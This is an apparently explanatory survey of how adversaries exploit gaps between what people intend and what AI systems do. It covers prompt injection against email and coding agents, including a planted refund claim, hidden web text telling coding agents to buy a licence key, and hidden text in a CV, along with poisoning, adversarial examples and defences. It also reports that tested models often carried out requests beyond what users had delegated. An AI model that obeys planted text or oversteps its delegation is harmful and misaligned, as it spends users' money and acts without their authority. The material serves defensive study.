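# How adversaries exploit the gap between what people intend and what AI systems do

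## What the adversary exploits: intent, instruction and action

Adversarial manipulation of an AI system means finding or creating a case where the system does something the people behind it did not want, and benefiting from the result. It is partly a problem of computer security and partly one of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first poisoning attacks, which corrupt training data, to 2006 against worm detection and 2008 against spam filtering. Since then, companies have connected AI systems to mailboxes, web browsers and payment software, so a system that has been fooled can now act on the mistake.

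Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise her mail. In one message, based on an example in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), the sender asks for a travel refund and falsely states that the department head has approved it. If the assistant pays the refund, the sender gets the company's money without breaking into anything. The message contains no code and no order to the assistant, and an honest employee with a real approval might have written the same words.

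The user here is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts. Her *intent* is what she wants done, including limits she would state if asked. An *intent-action gap* is any case where the system's action differs from what its principal intended, such as making a payment when she asked for a summary.

### From intent to action

A user who asks an AI assistant to "summarise my mail" leaves out nearly everything she has in mind. She may want the urgent items first. She certainly doesn't want the assistant to pay anyone, but she wouldn't think to say so, even to a human secretary. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian observe that users typically grant autonomy in casual, ambiguous language. More careful language would only partly help. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI, points out that it is hard to specify a broad objective that captures everything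 people care about.

So the machine has to fill in the rest based on its training. An email assistant is a learned system, which means its behaviour comes from examples, not from rules a programmer wrote, as in an ordinary program. During training, an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a score of how badly it does on those examples. After training, the system has to handle inputs that were not among them. A language model is a learned system that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, and it writes whole answers by repeating that step.

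A language model trained only to predict text doesn't make a useful assistant, since it may continue a question with another question. Developers therefore train it further on human feedback. People compare answers and mark the better one, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those judgements. The developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Nobody in this procedure writes down what the user wants, and the language model's habits come from a prediction of what raters would approve of.

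The reward model's prediction can go wrong in ordinary ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives length as an example. If longer answers happen to be better because they are more informative, the reward model may learn to score length itself, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The raters can also be wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and that a model may still behave poorly on inputs unlike those in its training. An assistant whose raters liked prompt, obliging replies could have learned to oblige whoever is writing to it.

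The assistant then has to interpret the instruction, including its *delegation*, the range of actions the principal has authorised. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a good standard for this, that an agent should infer helpful steps but not invent new authority. The standard is hard to apply because planning a trip or tidying a code repository consists largely of steps the user never mentioned.

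Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured how often models misjudge the range of actions a user has delegated. In each of 300 scenarios, a user delegated one kind of action, and a sender then requested something outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. When the models had first seen between one and ten legitimate requests from the same sender, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%, and the models still carried out well over 90% of what the user had delegated. A language model wrote the scenarios and the researchers checked them by hand, so the exact rates may not carry over to real offices. The models misjudged plain requests that nobody had tuned to deceive, though 129 of the 300 asked for something destructive, an impersonation or a data leak.

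The last link is action. An *agent* is a language model that takes actions through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works in a loop. At each step, the model receives the user's prompt, the record of earlier actions and their results, and any stored memory. It then produces an action, usually a tool call, and the result is added to the record for the next step. The refund message enters as one of those results, so the model receives it in the same context as the user's own request.

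The reason for the act gets lost here. The payment system receives a well-formed request with valid credentials, and the request looks the same whether the user wanted it or a stranger did. Siu and colleagues give the example of a command to delete a file, where the same text is housekeeping in one context and sabotage in another. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, add that the authority may by then have passed from a human user to the company that deployed the agent, to a main agent, to sub-agents and to the tool. In their view, checking that the agent holds a credential establishes little, and someone has to check that the right principal authorised this particular action, within the scope she meant.

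### Adversaries, accidents and misuse

Each link in the chain from intent to instruction to action loses something, even without an adversary. An *adversary* is a party that deliberately searches for such losses, or creates them, to serve its own goal. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) models the adversary as acting rationally toward a goal, given what it knows about the system and what data it can manipulate. A *threat model* states what the adversary wants, knows and can change. Once an analyst has fixed these three things, finding the best attack is an optimisation problem. *Wild Patterns* (2017) uses the same scheme for attacks on training data and on finished systems.

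Vassilev and colleagues group attackers' goals under the traditional security headings: stopping a system from working, making it produce the results the attacker wants, and extracting private information from it. Attackers' knowledge ranges from "white-box" attacks, where the attacker knows the training data and the model's design, to "black-box" attacks, where she has little more than the ability to send queries. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates this knowledge from access, meaning what an attacker can alter. It also notes that research often treats both as simply present or absent, although most real cases are less clear-cut.

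The refund sender wants money. She can put text into one mailbox but can't touch the model or the payment software. She may know only that the company uses an AI assistant, or she may have bought the same product and tested forty versions of her message on it at home. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) assumes the worse case, an *adaptive attacker* who controls at least one untrusted channel, knows the design including any defence, and revises the attack accordingly. The assumption is reasonable for a product with a million users because a single capable attacker can pass a working message to everyone else, though it looks harsh for one dishonest claimant. Narisetty and colleagues also note that disagreements over whether a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model.

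An attack differs from an accident because an adversary searches for inputs that make the system fail. If an assistant mishandles one message in ten thousand, a normal user might go months without receiving such a message, but an adversary who finds one can send it to everyone, every day. A low error rate on ordinary messages is therefore weak evidence about errors under attack. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws such as plain inaccuracy from their taxonomy because no attacker is involved, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also treats mistakes separately from misuse. But an adversary can later exploit the same flaw that caused an accident.

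In misuse, the principal is the bad actor. If a user tells the assistant to write fraudulent refund claims and it does, there is no gap between her intent and its action, and the harm falls on someone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that future general AI aligned with human goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse.

Whether an act counts as misuse or as an attack depends on which principal's intentions are considered. A company that deploys an assistant also has intentions for it, and usually writes them into standing instructions. When a user persuades the assistant to ignore those instructions, it does what she wants against the company's wishes. Siu and colleagues count this as an attack, because an authorised user's prompt conflicts with instructions of higher privilege. From the user's perspective it is misuse. Both descriptions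 are accurate, so any claim that a system "did what it was told" needs to specify whose instructions it followed.

### Measures that stand in for goals

Goodhart's law is a general reason why an adversary can expect to find gaps. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops this observation into a small theory, in which a "regulator" has a true goal *G* but can't act on it directly, so it keeps only states of the world where some measure *M* reaches a threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection breaks the statistical link between *M* and *G*.

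They distinguish four ways for the link to break, and three of them need no opponent:

- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) offers the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed its makers designed it for.
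- Causal: the regulator's own intervention cuts the connection. A teacher who alters test scores has raised the measure and taught nobody anything.
- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, breaks the link.

For the adversarial case Manheim and Garrabrant give a model in two lines:

*M*<sub>R</sub> = *G*<sub>R</sub> + *X*

*M*<sub>A</sub> = *G*<sub>A</sub> · *X*

The subscript R marks the regulator and A the other agent. *X* is anything that raises the regulator's measure without serving the regulator's goal. The agent picks its own measure after seeing the regulator's. If *X* averages zero and is unrelated to what the agent wants, the agent's measure is useless to it over all possible states, because multiplying *G*<sub>A</sub> by *X* flips its sign about half the time. But the regulator discards the states with low *M*<sub>R</sub>, and those that remain tend to have a high *X*.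 Among them, a high *M*<sub>A</sub> goes with a high *G*<sub>A</sub>. Because of the regulator's filtering, even weak selection by the agent can hijack the outcome.

In the refund case, the assistant can't observe whether the department head approved anything. It can observe only signs of approval: a name, a job title, a reference number, and the flat tone of office mail. In honest messages these signs accompany real approval, so a learned system comes to rely on them. The sender supplies the signs without the approval. She manufactures *X*, whereas the agent in the model only selects for it, but Manheim and Garrabrant doubt that this difference matters much to the dynamics.

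They use a separate name, the cobra effect, for cases in which the regulator's own incentive prompts the other agent to act. The name comes from a story, which may not be true, about a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed them. Usage in machine learning is less consistent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves "adversarial Goodhart" for a model that manipulates the reward model during its own training, and describes the models in its experiments as too weak to do that. In that usage the adversary is the model itself, whereas the refund sender is an outsider who exploits weaknesses that remain after training. Her attack doesn't require the model to be capable of manipulation.

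### The confused deputy

Goodhart's law explains the false signs, but not why a stranger's message can make an AI system act with the user's authority. Computer security has a much older explanation for that. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a system directory. Customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in that directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler held a licence for the directory, the operating system let it write to the file, and the billing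 information was lost.

The customer had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did, for a different purpose. According to Hardy, the fault was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's permissions, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. A program is a *confused deputy* when someone who lacks its privileges tricks it into using them. Hardy never calls the customer malicious, and the flaw would have been there even if the customer had only typed carelessly.

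None of the obvious fixes worked well. The compiler couldn't refuse all file names in the system directory, since someone with legitimate access might want output there, and a list of forbidden names would need a new entry for every new sensitive file. The engineers added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, then found applications that needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". His preferred remedy is the *capability*, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A file name alone gives no access, so the customer gives the compiler a capability for her own output file, and the compiler uses it to write there.

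The email assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has access to the user's mail and perhaps to payments, and it handles text from people who have access to neither. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the agent version of the problem as an authorized agent being put to an unintended use.

Hardy's remedy is hard to apply to language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. It compares *prompt injection*, text planted in an AI system's input that makes it act for the adversary, with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a stranger types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely, because a database engine treats commands and data differently and they can set the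 command before any user's text arrives. A language model has no such division. It receives the standing instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all as tokens, and predicts the next one. In the post's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in his CV telling the model to approve him.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed, but that with language models designers can only reduce the chance of a successful attack and the damage it does. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully stop these attacks, though his argument rests on how current models work and doesn't prove this for every possible design. The argument also concerns only the model. Software around the model can still refuse to carry out a payment, whatever the model outputs, so Narisetty and colleagues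 describe injection in agents as a problem of authorisation more than of content.

Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have trouble with the refund message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian stress that the problem is a factual claim in the message, which might have been true. An assistant that ignored all such claims would deny employees refunds that the department head had approved.

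### Two hard cases

Defining intent by the limits a principal would state if asked works well for the refund. Some other cases strain it.

Suppose the user tells the assistant to pay every approved refund by five o'clock. It pays the false one, whose only evidence of approval is the claimant's say-so, and she regrets it. She would surely have excluded such refunds if anyone had asked, so the payment followed her instruction but not her intent. Now suppose she dictates a furious reply to the department head, the assistant sends it, and she regrets it the next morning. The assistant did what she intended, because she would have stated no limit when she dictated it.

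A stricter standard would also count the furious reply as a failure. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several things a system might align with, including a person's intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, and what she would want if she were rational and informed. The last sounds the most caring, but it is also the most exposed to attack, because a system that acts on what the user would want if she knew more gives strangers a reason to tell it things she supposedly doesn't know. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that urges an assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client is about to leave. If that is true, confirming serves the user; if it is false, the email has used her interests to manipulate the assistant. The narrower standard therefore seems better for security, but it doesn't cover every kind of manipulation.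 It counts deceiving the user about facts as an attack, since she would have set a limit had she known them, but not persuading her to want something new.

A user with no settled intent is an even harder case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, which suggests that on some questions they have no preference until someone asks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may also be underspecified or misinformed. If a user says "sort out the refunds" and has no view on which to pay first, no order of payment can depart from her intent, and whoever describes the options to her influences what she ends up wanting. Choices that contradict one another give an adversary a further opening. The user's limits are more reliable than her aims here, because she can have no opinion about the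 order of payment and still firmly object to paying strangers who lie.

### Where the adversary can push

The input is the easiest place to attack, because anyone with the user's address can send text to her assistant. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists "input spoofing" among the ways that systems fail when several parties interact.

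An adversary needs more effort to reach the training signal but can gain more from it. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who control part of the training data, its labels, or the code of the learning algorithm. An adversary who slipped in enough examples of assistants obeying claims of approval, or who rated such behaviour highly when giving human feedback, might produce a system that treats the refund message as routine, so her later email would need no skill.

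An adversary can also exploit the user, who gives the instructions and often approves the result. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker of a predictive system might have, from control of training data to the ability to send queries, all of which concern the machine. Suppose the assistant asks the user before it pays. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends that such a request describe the actual external effect, since the person learns very little from a bare "continue?" But a full description can repeat the sender's lie: "Travel refund, approved by department head. Pay now?" If the user clicks yes, the assistant has followed an explicit instruction from its principal, and the sender still gets the money.

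## Adversarial inputs to learned systems

Most of the theory about attacks on inputs comes from work on image classifiers, learned systems that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that the system errs but people's judgement of the input stays the same. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and a Google network then labelled it a gibbon.

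In much of this research, the threat model allows the adversary to change each coordinate of the image (the brightness of one pixel in one colour) by at most a small amount ε. Without a limit, she could replace the panda picture with one of a gibbon, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate *x*<sub>i</sub> by a weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. If an adversary adds η<sub>i</sub> to each coordinate, the score moves by

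Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> η<sub>i</sub>

She may choose any η<sub>i</sub> between −ε and ε. To raise the score as far as possible, she adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the score rises by

ε Σ |*w*<sub>i</sub>|

With 10,000 coordinates, weights of 0.05 in absolute size, and an ε of 0.01, an adversary can move the score by 0.0005 per coordinate, or 5 in total. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.05, because the noise's signs are unrelated to those of the weights and most of the contributions cancel. A classifier can therefore handle noise well in testing and still fail against an adversary. The adversary's total effect also grows with the number of coordinates, while the limit on each one stays the same.

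Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for this to work, because designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. Their *fast gradient sign method* computes the gradient, which lists how fast the network's training loss rises as each coordinate changes, then moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. They tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.25. People can still read the altered digits easily because the originals are almost pure black and white. A type of network that misread about 1% of ordinary digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

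This explanation turned out to be too simple for real networks. If a network were linear around an image, the image and its altered version would lie in the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they don't, and that there is significantly more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This undercuts the assumption of local linearity but not the arithmetic, which only needs many small changes to push the score the same way.

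### Features that people can't see

The arithmetic explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not why a network trained on photographs would give any weight to patterns nobody can see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that it does so because those patterns predict the label. In their framework a *feature* is any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

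E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min<sub>δ</sub> *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

A *non-robust feature* helps predict the label on ordinary inputs but becomes unreliable when an adversary alters the input. In terms of Goodhart's law, it is a measure that tracks the goal until someone manipulates it. Ordinary training keeps whatever predicts the label, so it doesn't favor the features a person would mention, such as an animal's ears and tail.

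They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network classified a dog, for example, as a cat, and then relabelled the image "cat". To a person, the labels in the new training set are wrong. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

A new network trained with randomly chosen false classes got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original set and 10% for guessing. When each class was instead given a fixed false class, so that every dog was labelled a cat, the new network got 43.7% right. This lower score is the stronger evidence that the network learned from something people don't see. Everything visible in that set pointed to the wrong class, so a network that had learned from what people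 see would have done worse than guessing.

The same idea explains why an attack on one network often works on another. Two networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn similar non-robust features. An adversary who can't see inside a company's classifier can train her own, develop an attack on it, and then try that attack on the company's.

Several researchers published objections within months. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, argued that the altered images also carry faint traces of visible features, and that these account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. This objection is weaker against the fixed-class version, where the plainly visible features all mislead the model. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabeled, and it still worked on ordinary test images. He considers the original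 experiment a special case of learning from another model's errors. If he is right, the experiment is weaker evidence about what the photographs themselves contain.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples do not come from shared features. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained the same way, kept giving the right answer. With a limit of 8/255 per coordinate (8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255), his images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time, while images made by the standard method fooled it 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his images, the network trained on them classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all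 adversarial examples come from features, and that fixing the bugs would still leave the examples that do.

How common each type is depends on how much the adversary can change the input. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of the network under attack and checked whether each successful attack also changed the copies' average output. At a limit of 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks barely changed it, which indicates that they exploited quirks of one network. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. Repeating the relabelling experiment gave 62.0% accuracy with random false classes and 33.4% with fixed ones, so the original finding holds up reasonably well.

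Non-robust features may not count as information about the picture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built image sets that held only robust or only non-robust features. They then trained networks on each set in four ways, three of which use no labels. One of these three has the network fill in hidden patches of an image. In its worst case, the non-robust set retained 30.7% of the accuracy that the same method achieves on full CIFAR-10 images, while the robust set retained 79.1% in its worst case. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This matters for the theory, but classifiers trained on labels will still use these shortcuts and so remain vulnerable.

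Work from 2025 looks for the cause inside the network. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. Each feature then has its own direction *v*, but the directions overlap. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), a layer that tries to read how active feature *j* is gets

*a*<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub> (*v*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub>)

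where *a* is a feature's activity. The sum is interference from the other features. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so it stays small, but an adversary can activate combinations that no natural image produces. This is the linear arithmetic again, with features in place of pixels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes experiments on toy models and on ResNet-18, a common image network, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

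### What counts as an error

Whether a network's response to an adversarial input is an error depends on the standard used to judge it. A network that uses a non-robust feature does well by the standard of its training data. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people decide which changes to an input shouldn't matter. For a principal, the standard is her intent. If she wants the network to tell pandas from gibbons by features she can see, a label based on a pattern she can't see departs from her intent, however well the pattern predicts the animal.

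Human perception isn't a fixed standard either. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer that imitates the blur of the human eye to each of ten image networks, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. In the main test, the changes were 32 steps out of 255 in pixel value, which is noticeable on a screen but too small to make a cat look like a dog to someone with time to look. They showed 38 people each picture for about 63 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes.

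In the sessions with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on altered pictures than on clean ones. Poorer image quality might have caused that, so the researchers also tested pictures with the same alterations added upside down, which hardly affected the networks. Of the 35, 22 did worse on the properly aligned version than on the flipped one. Another test used slightly larger changes of 40 steps and offered people only wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the intended class more often than chance. With no time limit, people generally still saw the true class.

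A definition that relies on human judgement therefore has to specify whose judgement and under what conditions. The natural choice is a person with time to look, and by that standard the viewers who saw the images for 63 milliseconds were wrong, as were the networks. Their errors are weak evidence that such images mislead people at work, since even a careless glance lasts far longer.

Elsayed and colleagues point out that an adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake, and that a mistake isn't the same as a disagreement with human opinion. For example, whether a number is prime doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The correct label for an altered photograph is harder to define because the image no longer shows a real scene, so the researchers used the label that people had given the clean version.

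A wrong label does harm only if a person or system acts on it. A person who checks the output may catch the mistake, but an adversary can also try to steer that person's decision. *Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) reports that, of 9,275 papers searched on adversarial examples, nine dealt meaningfully with human factors such as trust.

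### Training against the worst case

An obvious defence is to train the network on attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this *adversarial training* as a min-max problem:

min<sub>θ</sub> E[ max<sub>δ∈S</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, *L* is a loss that rises as the answer gets worse, and *S* is the set of changes the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the adversary's problem of finding the change that most increases the loss on a given image. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average. In practice, the developer attacks each image with several small gradient steps, bringing the change back within *S* after each one, and then updates the weights on the altered images.

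If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no allowed change would fool the network. But nobody can compute that loss exactly for a large network, so the guarantee depends on how closely the attack used in training approximates it. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and kept reaching local maxima with similar loss. They took this as a sign that other attacks using gradients wouldn't find a much higher loss. This conjecture has decent experimental support, but an adaptive attacker can still test it.

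A network's robustness depends a good deal on which attack is used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on examples from their one-step attack, which cut its error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that when the attack is allowed to change inputs by larger amounts, networks trained this way overfit to the one-step examples and show no robustness to attacks with several steps.

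Their own CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under their hardest attack, at a limit of 8/255. It scored 87.3% on unaltered images, about eight points below the 95.2% reached with ordinary training. The method also needs bigger networks, since small ones sometimes learned only to give the same answer for every image, and the extra attack steps multiply the computation needed for training. Protection weakens beyond the chosen limit. An adversarially trained network in the experiments by Crawford and colleagues scored 61.6% at 8/255 and 14.2% at 16/255.

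### A certified radius

Attackers have broken many defences that looked good in their inventors' tests. *Randomised smoothing* instead provides a mathematical guarantee that covers every change up to a given size, including those made by attacks nobody has thought of. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) take any ordinary classifier, run it on many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation σ, and return the most frequent answer.

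Suppose the classifier gives the top class with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> under this noise and the runner-up with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>. Then no change shorter than

*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

can alter the smoothed answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ at 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> at 0.9 and *p*<sub>B</sub> at 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

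The proof is easiest to see with two classes. The adversary's change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among classifiers that give the top class with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> on the original cloud, the one most easily upset has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Even that classifier gives the top class more than half the time if the shift is shorter than σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>). The argument covers the worst case, so it needs no assumptions about how the real classifier works, which is why it applied to networks too large for the other certification methods of the time.

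The certificate promises a stable answer, which may still be a wrong one. It also holds with high probability and not with certainty, because the developer has to estimate the two probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues measured the price on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Length of change | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
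| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. A radius of 1.0 covers a change to a single pixel across its full range, or to 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each. Changing every coordinate of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8 steps would give a length of about 12, well beyond anything in the table. More noise would extend the radius, but it would also obscure more of the picture. Each answer also takes many runs of the network instead of one.

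### Beating a superhuman Go program

The board game Go can help test whether these problems are peculiar to pictures, where somebody has to choose a limit and a human standard. In Go, the rules limit the adversary to legal moves, and the score determines who won.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go better than any human. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not good at Go. It drew KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the ring, and KataGo didn't detect the danger until too late. Human experts learned the technique and used it to beat strong programs without a computer's help.

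The follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on hand-built positions from the known attack. The second trained KataGo over repeated rounds, each against a new adversary. The third replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type. Some defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained adversaries won about 90% of games against the program trained on hand-built positions and about 80% against each of the others.

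Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. The defended programs had learned to handle particular versions of the trick without learning what was wrong with the position. This is discouraging because Go should be an easy case. The game is narrow, the rules are exact, and the program already plays far better than its human opponents. These results describe the defences available in 2024, and a later program might do better, but superhuman average play is evidently poor evidence that a program can resist such attacks.

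### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

The networks that Crawford and colleagues trained give a rough idea of image robustness in January 2026, although they were built to study attacks, not to set records. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 94.1% on unaltered images and 0.7% under attack at 8/255. The adversarially trained one scored 87.8% and 61.6%. The 61.6% looks like progress from the 45.8% of 2017, though the attacks and networks differ too much for an exact comparison. Ordinary training still gives practically no protection, and adversarial training still lowers accuracy on unaltered images by several points.

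Language models don't fit this scheme as well. Every pixel in a picture can change slightly without anyone noticing, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so there is no obvious set *S* of harmless changes to search. Developers train language-model agents on attacks, but they have to decide which attacks to include. Language models also meet the conditions for interference. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* notes that Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, uses 4,096 dimensions to choose among more than 128,000 tokens. These figures don't show how often an attacker could exploit interference, and she may not need to, since the models that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested often overstepped their delegation on plainly worded requests.

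The false refund message isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense, because the assistant's mistake doesn't depend on reading the text differently from a person. A human clerk might believe the message too. Making the assistant robust to small changes in its input wouldn't help.

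## Instructions and false facts planted in data

A language-model agent reads sentences and acts on them, so an adversary can write down what she wants it to do. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents, sorts prompt injection by where the text enters. In *direct* injection, the adversary types into the prompt herself, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules. In *indirect* injection, she plants the text in something the agent will read later, such as an email, a web page, a file or the output of a tool. An indirect attack usually harms a user who made an honest request and never saw the planted text. Most research on agent security concerns indirect injection.

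### From a web page to an action

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix an error. The agent searches the web and opens what looks like a software library's documentation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a real page of this kind, which the security company Zscaler found. According to text on the page, any AI coding agent had to buy a $3 licence key to fix the error, and payment instructions followed. The scammers had pushed the site up the search results. They hid such text from human readers by placing it off the screen or in data that only machines read.

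A person sees the page as the browser draws it, but many agents receive the underlying text, including hidden lines, in the same context as the user's request. Real documentation often tells readers to install or register something, and a useful coding agent has learned to follow such steps. If the model treats the payment as another step towards fixing the error, it outputs a payment call, which the surrounding software carries out.

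Planted text can also reach an agent before it runs any tool. The agent chooses between tools by reading their descriptions, and *SPA* points out that a malicious description can bias that choice.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

SQL injection depends on punctuation. Suppose a website asks for a customer's name and pastes it into a database command, between quotation marks that show where the name starts and ends. An attacker types a name that contains a quotation mark, followed by her own command. The database's parser, which works out the structure of each command, takes her quotation mark as the end of the name and treats the rest as a command to execute.

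A *parameterised query* prevents this attack. The website sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and the parser works out the command's structure before the slot is filled. The name then goes in as a value that is never parsed, so no character in it can become part of a command. This works for every possible name, so the programmer doesn't have to recognise an attack or anticipate every trick.

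A language model has no such step, because it processes every token in the same way, whoever wrote it. A developer can put markers around an email and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. But the markers are tokens too, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training. David C accepts that such marking makes injection harder, and he also lists training models to prioritise instructions over data as a defence. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword the text.

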